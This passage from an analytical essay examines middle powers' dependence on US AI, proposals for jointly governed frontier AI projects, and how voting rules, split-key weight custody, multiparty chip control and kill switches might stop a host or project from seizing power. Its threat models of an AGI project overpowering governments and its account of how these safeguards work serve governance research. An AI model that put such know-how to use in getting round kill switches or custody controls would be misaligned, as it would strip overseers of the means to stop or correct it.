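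More money hasn't removed this reliance. G42 is building a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate its first large section. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. If each equals about 2.3 H100s, as Google's TPUv7 does, the licence covers roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, less than a twentieth of OpenAI's compute at the end of that year. The UAE could afford far more chips, but it needs American permission to import them. In July 2026 G42 also joined an alliance for open models that Nvidia had started, according to *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026).

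The two countries have also agreed to put a new supercomputer in India, according to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026). Emirati money will pay for it, the American company Cerebras will supply the chips, and Indian law will govern the data, which must stay in the country. India gains control over its data, but not the funding or the technology. The machine's planned speed is 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion operations per second. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to about 8,000 H100s, which is useful for research but far too small for a frontier project.

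Joshi concludes that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most countries, and cites a Center for a New American Security finding that Nvidia supplied the chips for 52% of the national AI infrastructure projects the center tracked. She recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country chooses its dependencies and spreads them across several partners. This protects against losing one partner, but much less against an American export order, since most of the alternative partners also use American chips.

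### The case for building together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for a joint project. Its 29 authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, argue that countries without frontier models have to choose between dependency and weakness. Countries that adopt American or Chinese models expose themselves to data theft, worse terms and sudden restrictions, but those that avoid these models may fall behind in productivity, science and defence. The June order, seven months after the paper was published, was an example of the risks of dependency.

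Open models make the choice less stark, but Abecassis and colleagues argue that these models lag behind the frontier and that governments may stop companies from publishing them once they become dangerous enough.

The economic argument for pooling is that training is a fixed cost. Ten countries can share it without any of them getting a worse model, and each would pay separately for its own use. If a training cluster costs $20 billion, each country would pay $2 billion, whereas ten separate national projects would need $200 billion in total to train equally capable models.

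The table gives their projections in billions of dollars.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading compute cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

They start from estimates for xAI, $480 million to train Grok 4 and $3 billion for the hardware that trained Grok 3, and assume that past growth continues at 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters. The projected cost of a run in year *t* is then

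0.48 × 2.4^(*t* − 2025) billion dollars.

Small changes in the growth rate greatly change the projected cost. If costs tripled every year, the 2028 run would cost $13 billion, about twice the figure in the table. Abecassis and colleagues urge caution about the figures and cite a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

### Testing the Blueprint's numbers

The projections cover one training run and one cluster. A frontier developer must also pay for staff, failed experiments, the next model and the computers that serve its users. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, almost nine times the projected cost of that year's leading cluster. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served customers. A joint project could leave that work to its members, but half of $50 billion is still more than four times the Blueprint's figure.

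Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a much higher estimate in an interview that Reed introduces on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for around $500 billion over four years. Buying the leading cluster in each of the Blueprint's four years would cost about $40 billion. I find Leicht's figure more realistic for a project meant to stay at the frontier. The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could afford it, because $125 billion a year is less than half a percent of their combined annual output. But it would be by far the largest research collaboration they have ever paid for.

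The compute figures are harder to interpret. According to the Blueprint's chart, in October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China had 231,000 and the rest of the G7 together had 79,000. But Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone two months later is 1,743,000, more than the chart gives for the whole United States. Comparing the two sources would put the rest of the G7 at less than 5% of OpenAI's compute.

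This comparison understates the capacity of the rest of the G7 because its figure comes from Epoch's database of large clusters, which covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, while the estimate for OpenAI is meant to cover the company's whole fleet. If the database missed the same proportion everywhere, the rest of the G7 had between 395,000 and 790,000 H100-equivalents, or 23–45% of OpenAI's total. A rough check supports the upper end. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and if Europe had 5% of them, that would be 800,000. The chart also leaves out South Korea, India, the Netherlands and other likely members.

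A joint project could use only a fraction of these chips. Many belong to American cloud companies, and the Blueprint advises against relying on foreign-owned compute. Others already run hospital software, online shops and university research. I therefore think pooled existing compute is enough for a respectable model but not for a project that competes with OpenAI.

The claim about talent is weaker than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited researchers listed under "machine learning" on Google Scholar, Abecassis and colleagues count 87 who come from, or now work in, a country other than the United States or China. A French scientist who has lived in California for 30 years would count towards the 87, and so would a Russian or an Iranian, whose country would be unlikely to join. The figure doesn't show how many of the 87 already live in a middle power, which a project's organisers would need to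 know before hiring. Citation counts also reflect influential papers from years ago, whereas a developer needs people who can run a large training project today, and frontier companies no longer publish much of that work.

Some of these researchers might still return. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, left to found a company based in Paris. The Blueprint aims to attract others with good salaries and a project whose purpose they believe in. According to the Blueprint, Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant compute because it had too few leading researchers. A joint project would have the same problem if each member insisted on hosting its own laboratory, so the Blueprint recommends fewer core facilities than members.

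They cite DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that good engineering can partly replace money. DeepSeek is weaker evidence if, as alleged, it distilled American models. Mistral's case shows how small the available budgets are. According to Nolan, it was in talks in June 2026 to raise $3.5 billion. That is 7% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute that year.

### Progress on Europe's gigafactories

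The Blueprint expected five European "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each, to be ready by 2027. The EU didn't open bidding until 30 July 2026. It now wants up to seven, four with at least 75,000 chips and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives a target of mid-2028 for starting operations. That date may slip too, because the EU's supercomputing body extended the deadline for bids in November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two closing dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

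Most of the money is also uncertain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan for €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors. Open Future found only about €1 billion of firm EU funding, which member states are expected to match. Further EU funding depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

If the EU built all seven at the minimum size, they would hold 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100s each, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, somewhat less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Chips bought in 2027 may be considerably faster, which would raise the total, but OpenAI's computing capacity will also have grown by then.

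The EU and its member states would control only part of this capacity. They will buy computing time from the private consortia that will own and run the sites. If their share of the time matched the third of the funding they plan to provide, they would have about 460,000 H100-equivalents across seven sites, roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A government that wanted to train a frontier model would have to persuade the other governments to give it most of that time for months.

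The chips will mostly be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. Europe would still depend on the United States, but it would have more time to respond to a cutoff. The June order removed a model within hours, whereas a ban on chip exports would leave installed chips running. This protection would fade as American rivals added compute. If a European project started with as much compute as an American rival and could buy no more, while the rival tripled its compute every year, the project would have a ninth of the rival's compute after two years.

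Joint projects outside the EU are at an earlier stage. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, which *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes as a platform for practical cooperation. The two countries also named LawZero, Bengio's non-profit for safer AI designs, as a possible partner. Canada's new national strategy promises work with allies on research, talent, compute and procurement (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). The Blueprint proposes pooling these, but neither announcement commits any countries to training a frontier model together.

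### Four possible futures

Whether a joint model is worth hundreds of billions of dollars depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or cheap ones. The table's last column describes what each combination would probably mean for a country without a frontier model.

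| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Cheap models are good enough, and the countries that use them best gain most |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Everyone can get strong models, but slow institutions fall behind |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Access to the best models depends on relations with the United States or China |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The leading country has strong reasons to restrict access, and others need leverage |

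A joint frontier model would be a poor investment in the first two cases, since members could download something almost as good. It would be most valuable in a chokepoint world, but also hardest to build there, because the leaders' progress would come from access to large amounts of compute.

The two variables are linked, because faster progress widens the capability gap even if the lag in months stays the same. Suppose open models stay six months behind. If the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every six months, open models can handle tasks half as long, and if it doubles every three months, only a quarter as long. Open models trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months in 2026, so faster progress alone could move the world towards the bottom row.

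*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that middle powers compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies if they expect a small gap. This costs far less than training a model and brings benefits sooner. It also increases the damage if a supplier withdraws the model, because more hospitals and ministries will rely on it. Leicht seems to see adoption and joint development as compatible, since he has argued for both.

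### Holding a chokepoint

Some middle powers make products that American developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American developers also rely on Taiwan's TSMC and on South Korean memory. These countries could threaten to withhold their products if the United States withheld frontier models. Winter-Levy considers such leverage useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the dangerous ones.

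The June order is a discouraging test of this idea. Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. But the restriction ended after 18 days, so their governments had little time to use their leverage and may have seen no reason to start a trade war over it.

Carrying out the threat would also be expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing access to frontier models would cost South Korea $40 billion over a year, and that stopping its memory exports would cost it $10 billion a month. A two-month stoppage would cost $20 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 50% chance of restoring access. American retaliation would raise the required chance. The stoppage would at least have an effect quickly, because chip makers need memory constantly. If the Netherlands blocked new ASML machines, the United States might not notice a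 shortage of chips for a year or more.

Countries with leverage in the supply chain are also vulnerable to pressure from the United States. ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources made in California, and the United States has already persuaded the Dutch government to keep those machines from China. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, adds that nobody knows which companies will control the chokepoints of the 2030s. A government that wants a future chokepoint has to invest in several candidates and accept that most will fail.

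The US government is trying to tie these suppliers more closely to itself. Its Pax Silica alliance, which aims to secure chip supply chains against China, includes Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) describes new expansion plans that the United States announced on 25 June, while these countries were still cut off from Fable 5. Members could have asked for guaranteed access to models in return for their cooperation. Such an agreement would cost much less than a joint frontier project and would add no new developer to the race, though a later president could break it.

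### What a third pole would change

A successful joint project would mainly make its own members less dependent on the US and China. They would have a model that neither government could switch off, and more bargaining power when buying others. Countries outside the partnership would gain a third supplier. Abecassis and colleagues expect this supplier to be less likely to cut customers off, because members with different interests would have to agree. That seems right when a cut-off would hurt a member's allies or trade, but less so when all the members support it.

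The project could also help guard against a seizure of power, because an American president would find it harder to silence than developers in the United States. A developer in Paris or Montreal could examine American models and publish its findings without risking an American government contract. It would need to be nearly as capable as the companies it was watching, and the United States could still put pressure on it by threatening its supply of chips.

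Whether the partnership would add another competitor to the race depends on its goal. The Blueprint says the partnership should reach the frontier and perhaps surpass it, but it also says that members would benefit without leading. A project that tried to win would start from behind, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the weaker teams take the fewest precautions. It would also have to show results to a dozen parliaments that had paid for it. If the American government felt threatened, it might speed up its own developers or restrict chip exports.

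A project designed as a reserve would have less reason to hurry. Its members would need a model good enough to keep their hospitals, banks and armed forces working if they lost access to every American model at once, and a model six months or a year behind the frontier might be enough. They could finish their safety tests before each release even if OpenAI had already released a newer model. Their politicians would have to agree to spend billions on a model that was never the best, and getting that agreement may be harder than building the model.

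## Would one jointly governed international project be safer than many rivals?

Some proposals would merge the leading AI developers into one project that several governments own and direct, whereas a reserve model built by middle powers would add a developer to the frontier. The merged project's staff would have less reason to cut safety tests because they would have no commercial rival to beat. But the merger would also remove the competitors who, Davidson and Hadshar argue, are best placed to expose a coup, so the member governments would have to be able to stop one another from attempting one.

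### Four designs

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed design. It proposes that nine countries found a project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Five of the countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Anyone else in a member country would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

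Larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this because a project that is far ahead could stop for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing its lead. If the project's members never agreed to stop, they would have sped up AI without gaining the safety benefit of a pause.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a US-led partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies get technology and contracts according to how much they pay. The US government would make the decisions, and allies could object or leave. Private training would remain legal, but chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to it, so other companies would have to join or work with older chips. He ranks this design above private and purely national projects for legitimacy and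 safety, but below both for feasibility.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go much further. They propose making MAGIC the only organisation in the world allowed to train advanced models, and suggest limiting everyone else to 10²⁴ operations. That is a thousandth of Forethought's limit and a twentieth of what GPT-4 took in 2022, by Belfield's figures. They set aside whether governments would agree to this. *Taking control* (2023) would also make MAGIC responsible for preventing illegal development elsewhere, so the same institution would build the most powerful AI and police everyone else.

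CERN, the physics laboratory, is the usual model for a European AI project. European governments founded it in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone, and each member has one vote. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* applies this model to AI. An earlier version, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, put the budget at €30–35 billion over three years. The project could not stop OpenAI or Google from training models, so it would add a competitor, as the partnership in the Blueprint would.

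| Design | Members | Who decides | Other developers | Who can use the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founders, then others that buy in | The US on ordinary matters, with allied consent on major ones | Need approval for frontier training | Members, and restricted access for countries that follow the rules |
| US-led partnership (Belfield) | The US, democratic allies and companies | The US, after consulting allies | Join, or use older chips | The US first, then users in allied countries |
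| MAGIC | Open to all countries, ideally including the US and China | Member states jointly | Banned above a low limit | All members share vetted results |
| CERN for AI | EU and EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Member countries, advised by two expert boards | Carry on as before | Depends on the tier of membership |

Merging developers makes a model safer only if the project uses the time it gains. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) therefore treats a global project as only an indirect remedy that lets governments shift resources towards safety research. It also warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of the countries that created it.

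CERN is a weak precedent for governing a joint frontier AI project, because a particle accelerator does not give a country the means to win a war. CERN's members also had little reason to fear theft, since its purpose is open science.

### What Intelsat shared, and why

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought prefers Intelsat as a precedent because satellites were commercially and strategically valuable. The United States could have built a global satellite network alone in the 1960s. According to the paper, the country chose a joint network to win prestige in the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served mainly rich countries.

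The founders signed an interim agreement in 1964 and gave each country votes in proportion to its expected use of the system. The United States started with just over 60% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites. Members shared the profits according to what they had invested and could use all the inventions for free.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%. The Europeans could delay a launch by two months, but they couldn't stop it if those three countries sided with the United States.

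Intelsat worked well by its founders' standards. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, and members made most decisions unanimously. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, and COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979. This is the best evidence that a dominant country will keep a promise to give up control of a joint project.

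But the United States had less to lose by keeping that promise than it would with AGI. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a poor deal in 1964 and wait for a better one. If AGI helps its owner build better AI, the American lead could grow while the allies wait.

Military use is also harder to separate from civilian use with AI than it was with satellites. The armed forces built their own classified satellites, while Intelsat carried telephone calls and television. But the same AI model might write tax software and plan cyberattacks. Forethought thinks this would make the United States less willing to share the technology, and suggests limiting full access to a few close allies.

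The allies would be stronger in one respect than they were in 1964, when the United States needed very little European technology to build satellites. It now needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make AI chips. The allies could therefore demand better terms, although this would probably make the negotiations longer.

### Votes and voting power

A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Lockwood Payton, a political scientist, notes that researchers have studied this difference since the 1950s. One of the standard measures is the Banzhaf index. To calculate it, we list every possible group of members that has enough votes to win, and count how many of these groups would lose if a particular member left. The index is that member's count divided by the total for all members:

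*Bᵢ* = *ηᵢ* / (*η₁* + *η₂* + … + *ηₙ*).

Suppose country A has 49 votes, B, C and D have 17 each, and a decision needs 51. A wins with any one or two of the others, so six winning groups need A. The group of all four doesn't need A, because B, C and D have 51 votes between them. B is needed in only two groups, A with B and B with C and D. C and D are also needed in two groups each. That makes 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 cases in which a country is needed, and A accounts for six of them, so it has half the power.

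If A instead has 52 votes and the others have 16 each, A can win alone. All eight groups that contain A would lose without it, and no winning group would lose if any other member left. By gaining three votes, A has gone from half the power to all of it. The other three still own 48% of the project and can speak at every meeting, but they can't change the result of any vote.

Forethought's design gives the United States 52% of the votes and decides ordinary questions by simple majority, so the eight other founders cannot change the result of those votes even if they all vote together. Forethought intends this, and says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that the United States should "call the shots day to day" so that the project is acceptable to Americans and avoids getting stuck.

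A member of an international project can come close to sole control with less than half the votes. At ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, the EU has 45.6% of the votes and six other members have 9.1% each, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). ITER requires unanimity for many important decisions. If it decided everything by simple majority, the EU would need only one other member's support to win a vote, and all six would have to vote together to defeat it.

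| Votes and rule | Groups that need the largest member | Groups that need each other member | Largest member's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 17, 17, 17, with 51 to win | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| 52, 16, 16, 16, with 51 to win | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| ITER's votes, by simple majority | 62 | 2 | 84% |
| Forethought's founders, major decisions, at the start | 93 | 35 | 25% |

The last row shows why the voting rule for major decisions matters. These decisions include which company to hire, what values to give the model and when to deploy it. Forethought's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but its draft treaty mentions only the first condition. The United States may be able to meet that condition alone at the start. It would hold 52% of the equity, the eight other founders would hold 15% between them, 10% is for countries that follow the rules, and the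 project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. If unsold equity carries no votes, the United States begins with at least 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds required.

The second condition prevents this. The United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four could block it. Its share of the power would fall to 25%, although the index understates its position because nothing could pass without US support. The draft treaty omits this condition, so it could give the allies ownership and a voice but no control.

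The index also treats every combination of countries as equally likely, which is unrealistic because seven of the eight partners rely on the United States for their defence. Some dangerous steps may not count as major decisions, such as starting a training run, which isn't on Forethought's list. But the members would have to agree, by a two-thirds vote, on a safety policy for development, and they could use that policy to require approval for large runs.

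Stricter voting rules protect minorities but slow decisions. Posner and Sykes (2014) conclude in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that this tradeoff makes every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way. For an AI project, what happens when members can't agree matters a lot. A minority can force the project to take risks if training continues until two-thirds vote to stop it, or force it to wait if training stops until two-thirds vote to continue.

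### Could the first AGI project end up governing the world?

Forethought's case for sharing control rests partly on an extreme possibility. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), it argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone having planned it. The argument has three premises:

1. The project can make its AI follow instructions reliably, and its governing board has the final say over those instructions.
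2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that it soon leads to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.
3. Superintelligence lets the project overpower or outmanoeuvre every other government, unless they act quickly.

If all three are true, the board decides what happens next, even if it decides to give power back. Forethought infers that the possibility of a world government makes it more desirable for governments rather than companies to lead the project, for several democracies to share control, and for their agreement to be temporary. It does not claim that these features are best overall.

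The first premise could fail in two ways. The AI might not follow instructions, in which case the voting rules would hardly matter. Or the designers could build a model that refuses to help anyone, including the board, seize power. Forethought's draft treaty suggests something similar by requiring that the model not be loyal to any one country or person. A reader of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a copy of the note on LessWrong, objected that an AI that prevented anyone from overthrowing human rule would itself be the real ruler. That seems right for an AI that intervenes by force, but not for one that only declines to help.

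Forethought has become less confident about the second premise. *An international project to develop AGI* says in a footnote that its author now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only modestly and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes weaken the case for a single project of any kind.

Other governments would also have time to react, unless progress were extremely fast. Countries with nuclear weapons could threaten the project, and chip suppliers could cut it off. Forethought accepts that such threats might force a purely American project to share its model, but thinks they would be less effective against an alliance with more military power and the whole chip supply chain. A multinational project would therefore be more likely than a national one to end up governing the world, so it is safer only if its members can restrain each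 other.

Forethought supports that condition with a simple model. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, and *n* leaders would have to cooperate to take over the project, the chance of autocracy is 0.2ⁿ. With four leaders, it is 0.16%. But the United States can make ordinary decisions alone, so if controlling those decisions is enough to take over, *n* is 1 and the chance is still 20%.

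Even for major decisions, the formula is too optimistic. It gives a 0.0064% chance for six leaders, but an American president could choose any five of the eight partners, which raises the chance to about 0.2%. That is still very low, but it would rise to around 10% if the president could pressure reluctant allies into agreeing half the time. The safeguard depends much more on the allies' independence than on their number.

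The case for government leadership has a similar weakness. Forethought says that a company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and step in. Someone who mainly fears a world government might therefore prefer to leave AGI to companies. Forethought replies that the government would step in anyway, but hastily and without allies. The American order of June 2026 makes that reply more convincing.

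Forethought wants the members to negotiate a permanent agreement by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. This time limit may fail when people need it most, because nobody could make the project renegotiate if it already had overwhelming power. The limit would be more useful if progress were slow, because the members would still need one another when it expired.

### Who is left out, and what would China do?

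Forethought gives three reasons for excluding non-democracies from the founding group. The United States wouldn't accept a global democracy because it would lose most of its influence. It also argues that including everyone would add little moral diversity, because moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a far larger change than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. Finally, in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

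The first reason has some historical support. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted votes.

The argument about diversity is weaker, because the number of people represented is a poor measure of how much their values differ. The nine founders are home to very few of the world's Muslims or Hindus. The survey is also less reassuring than it looks, because the United States would make most decisions, so American opinion matters much more than the group's average. The founders also exclude some democracies, such as France and India, which would have to apply like everyone else. Forethought admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the best feasible option.

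China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier, but the terms would be poor. If China followed the rules without joining, it would have to stop training frontier models in return for about 1% of the equity, limited access to the project's models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it joined and bought all of the 23% on sale, it still couldn't block anything alone, because the nine founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough for a two-thirds majority.

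Belfield says a country that feels threatened by such a project can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten to use force. He expects China to worry less about a joint project than about a purely American one, because the United States could not easily plan a surprise attack without its allies finding out. This is plausible if the allies take part in decisions. But in Belfield's design they are only consulted, and the data centres are in the United States, so China might see little difference.

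If a joint project didn't include China, China would probably keep developing its own models, and the race would continue with fewer competitors. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two helped much less than having all of them keep to a common pace. Most of the benefit comes from ending the race, which such a project can't do alone.

Forethought also outlines an alternative that wouldn't require a merger. When AI reached certain thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. China could take part as a negotiator without handing its technology to an American-led project. But Forethought is unsure whether anyone could enforce the treaties, and a month is very little time to write even one.

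### What would stop the host from taking over?

Half of the data centres in Forethought's design would be in the United States. An American president could send soldiers to occupy them, or order the staff to stop obeying the board. Allies have lost access to a joint project before. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States ended their access after the war.

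Iran's experience shows that owning a share helps little in such a case. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a company whose uranium-enrichment factory was in France. After Iran's 1979 revolution, France refused to supply it with enriched uranium, even though Iran was still a shareholder.

Urenco is a more hopeful example. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and each has a plant on its own territory. No host has used its plant to force out the others. But the three were close allies making fuel for power stations, so none had much to gain from seizing the plant it hosted. Sharing the work also made theft easier. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

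Forethought would divide custody of the model's weights as well as the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and split the key so that no country could unlock them alone, for example by using Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7 and any two members should be able to recover it. The project chooses a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 3*x* + 7, and gives each member one point on it. One gets (1, 10) and another gets (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and read off 7. A member with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height.

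To require six of nine founders, the project would use a curve instead of a line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a₁x* + *a₂x*² + … + *a₅x*⁵,

where *s* is the key and the other coefficients are random. Any six points determine the curve, but five reveal nothing about *s*. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, because ordinary arithmetic would leak some information.)

This protects the weights only while they are in storage. The data centre has to decrypt them to train or run the model, and a host with physical access to the chips could try to copy the weights at that point. The founders would therefore need secure chips that keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor. Belfield also describes multiparty control, in which chips start a training run only after every party has approved it, so a president who seized the building could not start one alone. Engineers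 still have to develop this feature for the most advanced AI chips, and the American companies that design those chips might be able to build in a backdoor.

Forethought also wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches for the data centres. If any one of nine governments could shut down the project, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake or during an unrelated dispute, the chance of a needless shutdown would be 17% per year. If a shutdown required three governments, that chance would fall below 0.1%, but a host could escape punishment by winning over enough of the other governments.

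Forethought doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches on its territory. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. This would be easier to agree on but a much weaker safeguard. If the United States seized the American sites and copied the weights, its partners could destroy their half of the chips, but the United States would still have the model and the other half.

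Staff from many countries could make it harder for the host to seize the project, since a host that drove them away would lose people it needed to run it. But the host could also lock them out, as happened to Anthropic's foreign employees under the June order. Hausenloy and colleagues would avoid a dominant host by choosing a neutral country, such as Singapore. Singapore could not easily seize MAGIC, but it also couldn't defend the site against the United States or China.

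The allies' ability to punish a seizure would probably decline as AI improves. Early on, the United States would need foreign engineers, new chips and replacement parts, so its allies could do real damage by withdrawing them. They would have much less to withdraw once AI could do most of the research and the data centres had enough chips. The kill switches and secure chips would therefore have to be installed and tested before the project built AGI, while the United States still needed its allies enough to agree to them.

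## What does non-Western participation in AI governance change?

Most countries have no chip factories to use as leverage and would not be founding members of a joint AI project, so they can take part in governing frontier AI only through international forums. Several of these forums opened in 2026, and many more governments now have a seat than two years ago. No government can use these seats to stop a developer from training or releasing a model, but some seats give governments a say in how institutes test models and what help poorer countries can ask for.

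### Who takes part

In 2024 a UN advisory body counted the members of the seven most important international AI initiatives. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reports that only the seven wealthy countries of the G7 belonged to all of them, while at least 100 of the UN's 193 members, more than half, belonged to none.

Participation has since grown quickly. Stanford HAI reports that 60 countries signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although the United States and the United Kingdom refused. That August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that in 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to two, with the United States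 voting against. About 1,500 delegates attended the first Dialogue in Geneva that July, according to Yicai's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Later that month China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. It had 29 signatories on the first day and 38 founding members by November (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half of the world's population. Adding up their populations gives closer to two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40% of the members' total.

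A count like the 2024 one, repeated today with the Dialogue included, would leave out no UN member, because all 193 may attend. But attending gives a country very little. If governments had split two eight-hour days in Geneva equally among themselves, each would have had about five minutes to speak, and companies, researchers and everyone else would have had no time at all.

### Non-Western countries want different things

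The non-Western countries in these forums differ widely in how much computing power they already have. By Stanford HAI's count of AI supercomputers that governments own or support, China had 85 in 2025, Latin America and the Caribbean had eight, the Middle East and North Africa had three, and South Asia had two. The count doesn't account for size or include private machines, so it understates what the Gulf states can use. Still, the differences show why China and Togo would ask for different things.

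China already has frontier developers and wants to help write the rules. Basu (2026) argues in *China’s Pivot on Global AI* that China used to spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment and technical standards, and now also tries to reshape international institutions around state control of technology. India and the richest Gulf states want advanced chips and a share of the industry, which the United States can offer them directly.

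WAICO's membership reflects this difference. SESEC's list of members includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but not India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Oman is the only one of the six Gulf monarchies on it. India and the UAE instead joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance, which had 24 signatories by mid-2026, according to Brookings.

Low-income countries have the least to bargain with. At the Geneva Dialogue, Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, said that countries of the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) generally lack the capacity to assess AI technology, audit its security and set standards. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports that he recommended open-source AI because these countries can adapt it to local needs, and that he praised China's efforts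 to train them. He has an interest in praising China, but the lack of capacity he describes is real.

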